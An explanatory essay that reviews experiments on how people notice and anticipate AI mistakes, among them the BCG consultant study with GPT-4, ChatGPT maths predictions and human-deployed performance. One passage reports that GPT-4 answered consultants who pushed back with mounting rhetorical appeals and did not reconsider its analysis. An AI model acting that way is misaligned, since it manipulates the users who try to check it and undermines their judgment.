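A model's uneven skill does little harm if its users notice when it is wrong. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper published in the journal Organization Science in March 2026, describes the best-known test of whether users notice. The participants were consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which accepts about 1% of applicants, so they should have been better than most chatbot users at spotting a bad business recommendation. GPT-4 still led many of them to a wrong answer that they would probably have avoided without it.

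### Two tasks and three groups

The experiment involved 758 early-career consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants at that level. The researchers had 385 of them develop a new product for a fictional footwear company and the other 373 advise a fictional clothing company on its brands. Each consultant first did a similar task without AI, such as inventing a drink, to measure their skill. The researchers then randomly divided the consultants on each task into three groups. One worked without AI, one used GPT-4, and one used GPT-4 after a short training session on writing prompts.

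Both AI groups had access to the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023, through a chat tool that recorded their prompts and its replies. BCG counted honest participation towards annual bonuses and told supervisors who performed in the top 20%, so the consultants had good reason to try.

### Eighteen questions about a shoe

The product task had 18 questions and a 90-minute limit. The consultants proposed at least ten shoes for a neglected market or sport, divided the footwear market into segments, wrote slogans and a press release, and finally outlined a 2,500-word article. Three MBA students graded each answer from 1 to 10.

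| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Time to reach the last question | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Average grade | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

On average, the two AI groups completed 12.2% more questions, worked 25.1% faster and got grades about 32% higher. The 2023 working paper, which used two graders per answer instead of three, reported a quality gain of more than 40%. Graders with experience in footwear design later regraded the answers to all 18 questions and found gains of 36% to 39%. When graders with this experience rated only the creativity of single shoe ideas, the gains were 12% to 14%. GPT-4 helped on every measure, but the size of the quality gain depended a good deal on who the graders were and what they graded.

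Weaker consultants seem to have gained most. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports gains on the drink task of 31% for the bottom half and 11% for the top half. These figures compare people with their own earlier scores, which probably exaggerates the difference. Some people in the bottom half had scored low through bad luck and would have done better on the next task even without AI, while some in the top half had been lucky. Comparing each half with equally skilled people in the group without AI would remove this effect.

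Many consultants submitted GPT-4's text almost unchanged. The researchers measured the overlap between each answer and the most similar GPT-4 reply, with 1 meaning identical, and the most common average was about 0.87. Answers with more overlap got better grades. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own account of the experiment, concludes that people's attempts to improve GPT-4's drafts made them worse. That may be true, but another possible explanation is that people who wrote better prompts got better drafts, which needed less editing. The ideas from the groups using GPT-4 were also 41% less varied, so a firm that wants one very unusual idea might do better if some consultants work without GPT-4.

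### A case built to mislead GPT-4

The other 373 consultants had to write a 500- to 750-word note to the chief executive of Kleding, the clothing company, recommending which of its three brands (men's, women's and children's) to invest in to increase revenue. They received financial data in a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed how to read it. To take an invented example, a brand with falling sales looks like a poor investment until a manager mentions that its biggest shop was closed for half the year.

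BCG uses cases like this in job interviews. The researchers adapted one until GPT-4 got it wrong when given the instructions, the spreadsheet and the interviews. Consultants using GPT-4 could still solve it by thinking for themselves or by guiding the model through the problem.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
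| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

Of the 244 consultants with access to GPT-4, 65.2% chose the right brand, compared with 84.5% of those without access. The journal article's abstract describes the GPT-4 group as "19% less likely" to be right, but the fall is 19 percentage points. The relative fall is about 23% (19.3 / 84.5), which is the figure Candelon and colleagues give. The share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 15.5% to 34.8%. With groups of this size, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 28 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

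Judging by the group that worked without AI, about 206 of the 244 consultants with GPT-4 would have been right on their own. Only 159 were, so access to GPT-4 reduced the number of correct answers by a net 47, or nearly a quarter. But as a group, the consultants did not accept its output blindly. Most of those with GPT-4 still found the right brand, although the case was built so that its first answer would be wrong.

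Participants did not have to use GPT-4's answer, but almost everyone with access used the tool at least once. Many told Candelon and colleagues informally that they had found its reasons very convincing. GPT-4 gave these reasons after making its recommendation, so they may not reflect how it reached that recommendation. Even the consultants who had done best on the earlier task did 17% worse with GPT-4.

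### Training that may have made things worse

Consultants trained to use GPT-4 did worse than those given it without training, although the training warned against relying on it heavily for problems of this kind. According to Candelon and colleagues, the session lasted about 30 minutes, covered good ways to use GPT-4, and showed an example of it failing at reasoning. The consultants then practised with GPT-4 on the case they had just solved without it.

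Consultants who received training before using the AI scored 10.6 points lower than those who used it without training. If the training had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time, so the result is significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level most researchers require. The plausible effects of the training range from a benefit of about 1 point to a harm of about 22 points. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the training did harm, but it makes a large benefit very unlikely. This weakens the case that half an hour of warnings will stop people from relying on a model too much.

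Candelon and colleagues suggest that training made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. Practice may also have raised their trust if GPT-4 happened to do well on the practice case. Both explanations are guesses, but the times in the table fit them. The trained consultants finished about five minutes sooner than those who used GPT-4 without training, a difference significant at the 5% level. The case's solution depends on details in interview notes, so the trained consultants probably read the notes less carefully.

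Training had the opposite effect on the product task. The trained group got slightly higher grades than the untrained group and copied more of GPT-4's text. The training may have taught consultants to get more from GPT-4 and to accept more of what it produced, which helps only when the output is good. A firm that tested such training only on product ideas would conclude that it works.

### Wrong answers that read better

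Two sets of graders, BCG consultants and business school students, also scored the notes to the chief executive from 1 to 10 for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence, without being told which brand was right. The notes averaged 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4, and 7.3 with GPT-4 and training.

The improvement also appeared in notes that recommended the wrong brand. The scores in the table are approximate, calculated by adding the paper's estimates of GPT-4's effect to the averages for the group without AI.

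| | Wrong brand | Right brand |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 with training | 6.8 | 7.4 |

When consultants used GPT-4 and recommended the wrong brand, their notes scored about one point higher than those of consultants who recommended the right brand without it. A chief executive who received one of each and judged them by how well they read would probably invest in the wrong brand.

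Among consultants without AI, notes with the right recommendation scored about 0.6 points higher for coherence than notes with the wrong one, so coherence was weak evidence of good advice. GPT-4 raised the scores of right notes by about 0.7 to 1.5 points and of wrong notes by about 1.4 to 1.8. So for a reader who doesn't know who used GPT-4, a coherent note is better evidence that the writer had it than that the recommendation is right. GPT-4 therefore made fluent argument a less useful sign of competence.

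The wrong-brand column is less reliable than the other. Only 105 consultants chose the wrong brand, 20 of them without AI, so its scores could easily be off by a point or more. The comparison between those with and without GPT-4 is also not fully random, because GPT-4 affected who chose the wrong brand. The 20 who failed without AI were probably among the weaker consultants, whereas the 85 who failed with GPT-4 include many who could have solved the case alone and perhaps also write better. The researchers adjusted for the coherence of each person's earlier note, which should remove some of this bias. The overall gain in coherence doesn't have this problem, because it comes from comparing whole groups that the researchers formed at random.

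Some consultants questioned GPT-4's answer, but this seems to have helped them little. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a follow-up study of 72 BCG consultants who tried to check its output on a problem-solving task. The harder they pushed back, the more strongly its replies argued for the original answer. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) describes replies that added appeals to credibility, logic and emotion instead of reconsidering the analysis. It puts the study's size at 244 consultants, the same as the number who had GPT-4 on the brand case. If the 72 were among them, about 30% tried to check.

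Asking GPT-4 whether its answer is right is a poor check, because a model that missed a detail in the interviews is likely to miss it again. Rereading the interviews would have given a consultant independent evidence.

### How much one case can show

The researchers wanted a case that GPT-4 would fail, so they pretested and revised the brand case until it met that requirement. The working paper describes it as difficult to design because GPT-4 "proved surprisingly capable". The case shows that access to a model can make skilled people less accurate at their own kind of work, but it can't show how often this happens because it was chosen for GPT-4's failure.

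Whether a firm should use AI depends heavily on how often misleading cases like Kleding's come up. Suppose that a model raises the share of right answers from 85% to 95% on ordinary cases, but lowers it from 85% to 65% on misleading ones. If one case in ten is misleading, the firm's consultants are right 92% of the time with the model and 85% without it. The two break even when one case in three is misleading. These numbers are invented, apart from the rough size of the drop, and a single case isn't enough to estimate the real ones.

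The study also scored the two tasks differently. The product questions had no single right answer, and graders rated the responses on creativity, analysis, writing and persuasiveness. A false statement about the footwear market might have lowered a consultant's score only slightly. But the study scored the brand case by whether the answer was right. GPT-4 improved the graders' ratings on both tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that the persuasive part of the brand case lay inside the frontier. A task can therefore be inside the frontier on one measure and outside it on another, and part of the contrast between the two tasks comes from the choice of measure.

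This also weakens the claim that the two tasks seem equally difficult. The researchers designed them to be similarly complex, but a grade of 4.4 out of 10 and a success rate of 84.5% can't be compared on a single scale of human difficulty. The experiment therefore supports the practical idea of a frontier, beyond which using the model makes people's work worse, better than it supports jagged competence in the strict sense of a model failing at tasks that people find easier than the ones it can do.

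The experiment also does not show that success with GPT-4 on one task led anyone to trust it on another. No consultant did both the shoe task and the brand case, and the untrained group had not used GPT-4 in the experiment before receiving the case. People may well extend their trust this way, but the consultants' trust must have come from somewhere else, such as earlier use of ChatGPT or the quality of GPT-4's replies.

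The researchers preregistered the design, outcomes and main analyses, so they are unlikely to have picked the analysis that gave the most striking result. They did not preregister the idea of a jagged frontier or the details of the tasks, so the numerical results are more secure than the interpretation.

BCG helped design the experiment and collected the data, and several of the researchers worked there. The firm advises clients on AI, so it has an interest in showing that AI matters, but it has a less obvious reason to show its own consultants being misled. The consultants were mostly junior and were paid for quality within a fixed time, so the results may not apply to people with more experience or to jobs that reward speed.

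The working paper describes two ways that consultants who solved the brand case worked with GPT-4. "Centaurs" divided the work, for example by choosing the brand themselves and having GPT-4 draft the note. "Cyborgs" worked with it on every step, questioning its output and asking it to revise. The centaurs' method looks safer here because it leaves the decision to the person and still improves the writing. But the working paper doesn't report how often the consultants who failed used these methods, so it doesn't show that either one prevents errors.

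### Newer models and other workers

GPT-4 has long since been overtaken, and a current model might well choose the right brand, in which case a rerun would show a gain instead of a loss. That result would be weak evidence about the danger in general, because the researchers designed the case around one model's weaknesses. A fairer replication, like a fair test of jaggedness itself, would need cases that nobody had chosen for their difficulty to AI. Researchers would give each case to consultants with and without the current model and count the cases in which the model's help lowered accuracy. If such cases become rarer, people may also get worse at noticing them, because a user who has seen many right answers has little reason to check the next one.

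Later work in consulting doesn't settle this. Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024) describe a second large BCG field experiment in *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*, but they present it as a study of how people and AI should work together, not as a repeat of the brand case. Catalant's *The Expertise Ceiling* tested more recent models on specialised consulting work. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on operational problems such as planning warehouses and schedules. But models often made errors on complex problems of this kind, such as ignoring physical constraints or misjudging what a solution would cost compared with the problem it solved. Catalant sells access to human consultants, so it benefits from such findings. It also tested models working alone, so the study doesn't show whether a consultant would catch the errors.

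Experiments with other workers suggest that the harm is not limited to BCG or to one contrived case, though the workers harmed differ between studies. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* compares its results with several of these experiments. Choi and Schwarcz gave law students AI help on exams, and the weakest students improved greatly while the strongest did worse than without it. Otis and colleagues found no average effect among small business owners in Kenya, because the better performers gained from AI advice and the weaker ones tended to do worse when they followed it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI helped mainly the less skilled customer support workers and had almost no effect on the most skilled.

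These results would conflict only if AI's effect depended on a worker's skill in the same way for every task. A model can answer exam questions, so a weak student gains by copying its answers, while a strong student can lose by accepting an answer worse than their own. A business owner has to judge which of the AI's suggestions suit the business and then carry them out, and a weaker owner may do both badly. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the consultants too. The shoe questions resembled the exams because GPT-4's draft was usually good enough to hand in. The brand case required people to judge the draft, and consultants of every skill level did worse with GPT-4.

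## How do people infer what an AI can do?

The BCG experiment did not settle whether success on one task leads people to trust an AI with another, but some laboratory experiments test this directly. Researchers ask people how likely an AI is to answer a question correctly, show them how it did on a different question, and then ask about the first question again. The researchers know which questions the AI gets right, so they can compare people's expectations with its record.

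### Expecting hard problems to be hard for ChatGPT

Dreyfuss and Raux ran an experiment to test for human projection, the tendency to judge an AI by how hard tasks are for humans. They had adults solve 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems online to measure how hard each one was for people. The problems came from TIMSS, an international school test. They then gave the same problems to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time (August 2023).

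ChatGPT answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. But it failed about one problem in five whether people found the problem easy or hard, and a problem's difficulty for people explained only 0.2% of the variation in its results. Many of the problems had never been online, so memorised answers probably don't explain this.

Next, 911 other people predicted ChatGPT's answers, and 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen test-taker. Everyone tried to solve each problem before predicting, so they had a sense of how hard it was. They earned a small bonus for accurate predictions.

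| | Expected of a person | Expected of ChatGPT | ChatGPT's actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 64% | 80% | 82% |
| Success on the easiest problems | About 85% | About 90% | About 80% |
| Success on the hardest problems | About 30% | About 65% | About 80% |
| Drop in success when 10 more people in 100 get the problem wrong | 6.5 points | 3.2 points | About 1 point, which could be chance |

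People were nearly right about ChatGPT's average performance, but they overestimated its performance on the easiest problems by about 10 points and underestimated it on the hardest by about 15.

Their expectations fell half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person. This could mean that they only partly relied on human difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux describe this possibility with a simple formula:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

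λ measures how much someone relies on human difficulty, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). But the shallower slope could also mean that people projected fully and thought ChatGPT was very good at mathematics, since a very able person does well even on hard problems. To check, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the 10% of people most optimistic about human test-takers. This group's expectations fell by 3.5 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT. The comparison rests on only about 22 people, but it suggests that people judged ChatGPT much as they would judge someone good at mathematics.

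GPT-3.5's flat record on these problems is an extreme case. On the Korean entrance exam, someone who expected models to do worse on the harder questions would usually have been right. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection a bias either. Most users know little about how an AI works, so human performance is a natural first guess. Someone who learned about each kind of task separately would avoid the error but would need to see many more results.

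### One answer as evidence about another

In a later part of the experiment, people predicted whether ChatGPT would solve one very hard problem, then saw its answer to a different problem and predicted again. Dreyfuss and Raux randomly assigned them to see a success or a failure, on an easy problem or a hard one. Among the problems ChatGPT failed, about 9% of people had got the easy ones wrong, compared with 77% for the hard ones. The figures below are the slopes Dreyfuss and Raux estimated, multiplied by the gap in difficulty between the hard and easy problems.

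| | When judging a person | When judging ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss of confidence if the failure was on an easy problem | 11 points | 5 points |
| Extra gain in confidence if the success was on a hard problem | 16 points | 13 points |

All four effects were in the direction the ability model predicts, but for ChatGPT the effect of difficulty was much larger after a success than after a failure. An impressive answer therefore seems to distort users' expectations more than a silly mistake that might put them off a good AI.

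Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that one reason for the difference may be that people also reason directly from one problem to similar ones, and the problem they had to predict was very hard. Success on a hard problem then raises confidence both because it is a sign of ability and because the two problems are alike. Failure on an easy problem is a stronger sign of low ability, but the easy problem is less like the one being predicted, so the failure lowers confidence less than it otherwise would.

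Similarity matters even more when the questions come from different subjects. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including chemistry, law and logic puzzles. For each judgement, a person estimated the chance that an unnamed LLM would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimates. For example, they didn't use an AI's knowledge of a television sitcom to judge its arithmetic.

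Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and mostly used those pairs in the rest of the survey. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that had not, BERT identified the right one 81% of the time. A simpler method that used only whether the AI's first answer was right did so 60% of the time. People therefore seem to generalise in fairly consistent ways, which a program can learn from the text of the questions.

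BERT's predictions also resemble the ability model. It predicted a change of mind for 46% of pairs after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour hardly affected expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer lowered them. One participant explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether such inferences work better for people than for AI. They used questions in high school chemistry and simple logic, and told participants that the answers came from a mixture of people and AI systems, but not which were which. Participants' predictions were more accurate for people's answers, both when they were confident an answer would be right and when they expected it to be wrong. Participants couldn't tell the two apart, so they must have reasoned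 the same way about both, and that reasoning worked better on people. The human answers came from only 15 people and covered two subjects, so the evidence is suggestive rather than strong.

### Why using an AI for some tasks can be unstable

People learn more about an AI as they use it, but Dreyfuss and Raux argue that this may not correct their mistakes, because the tasks people give the AI determine what they learn about it. In their model, a firm assigns easy and hard tasks to people or to an AI. The firm knows how good its people are and judges the AI by a single ability. If the firm assumes that tasks are exactly as hard for the AI as they are for people, using the AI for only one kind of task is never a stable choice, even when it is the best one.

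In their later experiment, people solve 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solves 66% of both. The best policy is to give the hard problems to the AI and the easy ones to people. Suppose a firm does this and sees the AI solve 66% of the hard problems. By Rasch's formula, an agent that good at the hard problems should solve about 96% of the easy ones, so the firm gives the AI those too.

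The firm then sees the AI solve only 66% of the easy problems. If it still assumes the AI has a single ability level, the level that best fits both results implies success rates of 90% on the easy problems and 42% on the hard ones. Both estimates are wrong, but both are higher than people's success rates, so the firm keeps using the AI for everything. A firm that never tries the AI also keeps its beliefs, because it gets no evidence that could change them.

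The table extends the example to better and worse AI systems, on the assumption that each system does equally well on both kinds of problem and that the firm has tried it equally often on both.

| AI's success rate on both kinds | Best policy | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 23% | People do everything | People do everything |
| 23% to about 50% | AI does the hard problems | People do everything |
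| About 50% to 78% | AI does the hard problems | AI does everything |
| Above 78% | AI does everything | AI does everything |

As AI improves, such a firm starts using it too late and then uses it for too much. Dreyfuss and Raux prove a more general version of this result. The result might explain why some studies find that people avoid algorithms and others find that people rely on them too readily, since the same firm does both at different times.

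Dreyfuss and Raux tested the prediction with a delegation task. Participants assigned each of 60 problems, half of them easy and half hard, to a person or an AI, and learned after each choice whether it had been right. They then chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. One group dealt with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo whose answers appeared as if typed. The other dealt with a "black box" that the instructions described in impersonal terms. The researchers expected the impersonal version to reduce projection.

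| | Morgan (59 people) | Black box (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI everything | 34% | 15% |
| Gave the AI only the hard problems (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

A human-like presentation more than doubled the share of people who gave the AI too much. This result comes from the second sample, and the first only partly supports it. In the first, with 309 people, the black box also reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it didn't raise the share who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in the first sample misjudged which problems were hard for people. In the second they therefore labelled the two kinds "grade school" and "high school", and the share who made the best choice rose. Their explanation is reasonable, but they tested it on only 117 people.

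The experiment also counts against the strictest version of the theory. If everyone fully projected, nobody would have settled on giving the AI only the hard problems, but more than half of the people who used Morgan did, as did most people who used the black box. After seeing 60 marked results, most people can see that an AI is no better at easy problems than at hard ones.

The mistake also had a modest effect. With 20 problems to assign, the best split between people and the AI yields 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 if the AI does everything and 10.1 if people do everything. Using the AI too much therefore loses far fewer right answers here than refusing to use it. This would change if a wrong answer did harm instead of just earning nothing.

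### Mistakes that no person would make

Another experiment used a real chatbot, Dewey, which answers questions on ParentData, a parenting website founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey compares a parent's question with a list of prepared questions and returns the answer to the closest match. People have checked all the answers, so the advice is sound, but Dewey sometimes answers the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat brand to buy, Dewey might explain whether to install the seat in the front or the back, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Neither reply helps the parent, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

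Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real chatbot conversations in which two users had asked the same question in different words and received equally useless replies. Parents had rated one reply in each pair as a much more reasonable misunderstanding than the other. The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents three conversations with useful replies, followed by two with useless ones. One group saw the more reasonable useless replies, and the other saw the less reasonable ones. Each parent could then choose a free link to the chatbot or to a collection of articles.

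Among parents who had seen the chatbot make reasonable mistakes, 49% chose a link to it, compared with 39% of those who had seen it make unreasonable ones. Unreasonable mistakes also lowered parents' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable mistakes did. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used the chatbot. That is only about 15 and 6 people, so the choice of link is much better evidence than the later use.

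The parents may not have been wrong to react this way. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that both kinds of mistake are equally poor evidence of Dewey's quality, because Dewey doesn't measure similarity as people do and is accurate overall. But its wildest mistakes could still be informative even if it is accurate overall. A chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food might also handle unusual wordings worse, and a parent has no way of knowing whether it does.

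Reasonable mistakes can, however, be more dangerous than silly ones. Someone who asks about car seats will notice if the reply is about baby food, but may miss that a reply about car seats answers a slightly different question. Users who want to avoid being misled might therefore prefer a chatbot that makes sillier mistakes.

Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings of their answers. In an interview for MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggests that training should also take into account how much each mistake damages trust. This could make a model easier to use by bringing its failures closer to what people expect. But training could also reduce the damage to trust by making mistakes look more plausible, without making the answers any better.

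### Why a better model can do worse in use

A benchmark uses the same questions for every model. Users choose what to ask, and they choose differently for different models. Vafa and colleagues therefore distinguish two measures of performance:

fixed-test performance = Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x))

human-deployed performance = Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

Here x is a question, f is a model, and t is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. In the first formula, p(x) is the question's share of the test. In the second, h(x | f) is its share of the questions people choose to give that model. A model can therefore do badly in use because it gets many questions wrong or because people tend to give it the ones it gets wrong.

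Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models that can both do arithmetic. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user sees that the weaker model can do only arithmetic and uses it for nothing else. The same user sees the stronger model solve a multivariable calculus problem and trusts it equally with all three subjects.

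| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Right | Right |
| Single-variable calculus | Wrong | Wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | Wrong | Right |
| Score on a test with equal numbers of each | 33% | 67% |
| Subjects the user gives it | Arithmetic | All three |
| Human-deployed performance | 100% | 67% |

The stronger model correctly answers every question the weaker one does, and others too, yet its users get a wrong answer one time in three. They would do better with it than with the weaker model if they knew to avoid single-variable calculus. Vafa and colleagues prove that users can do worse with the stronger of any two models like these, as long as the stronger one makes at least one mistake and the weaker one gets at least one answer right. The proof uses a hypothetical case in which people ask the stronger model only a question it gets wrong, so it doesn't show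 how often this happens.

Human-deployed performance also leaves out the questions that people don't ask. Suppose a user has 100 questions in each of three subjects. The user asks the weaker model only 100 of them, and it answers them all correctly. The user asks the stronger model all 300, and it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −c, the weaker model is worth 100 and the stronger one 200 − 100c. The stronger model is therefore better if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good. That is probably the case for a student checking homework, but it isn't for an engineer calculating the load on a bridge.

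To find out whether real models show this reversal, Vafa and colleagues compared eight of them at different levels of caution. They scored each prediction with the formula

score = y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and b is the person's confidence that it would be right. Confidence in a right answer raises the score, and so does doubt about a wrong one. The larger α is, the more the doubt counts. An α of 1 represents someone who uses an answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and an α of 99 someone who requires 99%. The table gives five of the eight models, with each column scaled to run from 0 to 1.

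| Model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (largest version) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (smallest version) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 ranks first at the 50% threshold but last at 99%, where the small model Alpaca ranks first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give users false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

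The evidence for this is thin. GPT-4 leads by 0.041 at 50% but trails the best model by only 0.013 at 99%. Vafa and colleagues tested each model on 500 pairs of questions, so a gap this small may be due to chance. Under another scoring method, GPT-4 is the best model at 95% and the worst only at 99%.

At the 99% threshold, almost all of the score's weight falls on questions that the model got wrong, so the score is close to people's average doubt about those questions. People were slightly more than 60% confident in the wrong answers of both GPT-4 and Alpaca, with a difference of one or two points. The score doesn't reflect that GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers. It is therefore evidence that people found GPT-4's mistakes slightly harder to anticipate than Alpaca's, but not that cautious users would end up with more mistakes if they used GPT-4.

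This comparison also relies on BERT's predictions of what participants would believe after seeing each answer, because nobody could ask them about every pair of questions and every model. The participants who supplied BERT's training data did not know which model they were judging. Real users know when they are talking to a famous model, and might trust it more or check it less.

The failures look real. For example, the largest Llama-2 kept track of players who swapped positions in a football match, then failed a second puzzle with almost the same wording. Participants who had seen the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second one right. So the reversal is plausible, but the table is weak evidence that it happened with GPT-4.

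### An experiment in which easy mistakes cost little

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people stopped using simple algorithms after seeing them err, and judged them more harshly than they would judge a person. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2022, Andrea Papenmeier and colleagues found that people thought a program was less accurate when its mistakes were on tasks labelled "easy" than when they were on tasks labelled "difficult" or "impossible". Together with Dreyfuss and Raux's results, these findings suggest that people would abandon a jagged AI faster than one that made the same number of more human-like mistakes.

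Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, with 577 American adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written descriptions. Each person watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from three connected boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for half the participants and on the most complex for the other half.

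The participants then had to produce new diagrams. They could pay to use the tool for each one, and earned 50 cents if it drew the diagram correctly. They stated the most they would pay, and a random price determined whether they got to use the tool. This method gives people a reason to state their true limit, because their bid affects whether they pay but not how much.

| | Average bid |
|---|---|
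| Saw one failure in ten | 27 cents |
| Saw three | 24 cents |
| Saw five | 21 cents |
| Saw failures on simple diagrams | 23 cents |
| Saw failures on complex diagrams | 25 cents |

More failures lowered the bids, as Anthis and colleagues had predicted. But failures on simple diagrams did not lower them significantly more than failures on complex ones. The estimated difference was about 1 cent, with a plausible range from about −1 to 3 cents. Anthis and colleagues had also expected the difference to grow with the number of failures, but it did not.

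This is good evidence against a large effect, because the study had preregistered predictions and was designed to detect a difference of 5 cents. It is much weaker evidence against a small effect, because two extra failures lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, and the study could have missed an effect of that size from failing on simple diagrams.

### What could reconcile the results

The results probably differ partly because the experiments measured different things. Dreyfuss and Raux asked people directly how likely ChatGPT was to be right, whereas a bid also depends on other things. Bidders had to describe the diagram themselves, so someone who trusted the tool but doubted their own instructions would bid low, as would someone who disliked gambling. People who had seen the tool succeed nine times in ten should have bid about 45 cents if they considered only its record, but they bid 27 cents.

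Bids also changed less than the tool's success rate warranted. Between one failure and five, the success rate fell by 40 points, which lowers the expected value of a 50-cent reward by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents, or about 30% of that amount. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, an easy failure lowered confidence by about 5 points more than a hard one, which is worth about 2.5 cents on the same reward. If bids respond to only 30% of such a change, the expected difference in bids is less than 1 cent, about what Anthis and colleagues found. This is a rough calculation across two different tasks, but it means the results may not conflict.

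Another result of the diagram study supports this explanation. Anthis and colleagues also asked people before and after the experiment how much they agreed with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". Failures on simple diagrams reduced agreement significantly more than failures on complex ones. People's trust in AI may therefore have changed a little without changing how much they relied on it.

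The parents' choices changed much more, but they were choosing between two free links. When the alternatives are nearly equal, a small loss of trust is enough to change which one people choose.

The tasks also differed in what made them hard. In the mathematics experiment, nearly everyone could solve the easy problems and about three-quarters of people failed the hard ones. In the diagram experiment, a complex diagram was hard mainly because it takes longer to draw. Almost any adult could draw seven boxes with a fork if they had time, so failing to draw them is not much more excusable than failing to draw three boxes in a row. The ability model would therefore predict only a small difference.

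Anthis and colleagues emphasise how easily people could see the pattern of failures. They distinguish alignment, which is whether an AI's failures match what a user expects, from clarity, which is whether the user can tell where it will fail. A calculator's abilities are very different from a person's, since it can multiply huge numbers but can't hold a conversation, yet people readily rely on it because they know what it does. In the diagram experiment, participants saw ten results in order of difficulty, with all the failures at one end, which made an unusual pattern easy to learn.

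Average bids may not show whether people learned the pattern. Someone who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, and still have the same average bid as someone who ignored difficulty and bid the same for everything. The delegation task is a useful comparison because it also had a clear pattern to learn, and more than half of the people in it learned to give the AI only the hard problems.

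In ordinary use, people see one answer at a time, on subjects they choose, and often don't find out whether it was right. They rarely see results sorted by difficulty, so the diagram experiment is better evidence of how people react to jaggedness they can see than to jaggedness they have yet to discover. Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up in which failures depend on something less obvious, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels. They expect unpredictable failures to put people off more than failures on easy tasks do.

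People's expectations may also have changed since December 2023, when Dreyfuss and Raux collected predictions about ChatGPT and many people had little experience of chatbots. Stories about models that can't count the letters in "strawberry" are now familiar, and people who have heard them may not be surprised when an AI fails at something easy. There is a hint of this in Anthis and colleagues' diagram experiment. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five failures on simple diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on complex ones. The two groups who followed AI more closely showed no such difference. But this result comes only from an exploratory analysis with many comparisons, and people who follow AI news differ from others in many ways, so the explanation needs a separate test.

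### Newer models and more experience

None of these experiments compares people's expectations with the actual performance of a recent model. The latest version of Dreyfuss and Raux's paper, from February 2025, uses GPT-3.5's answers from 2023. The strongest model that Vafa and colleagues tested was GPT-4. Anthis and colleagues published their study in 2026, but they decided which diagrams the tool would fail on, so its failures didn't depend on what any current model can do.

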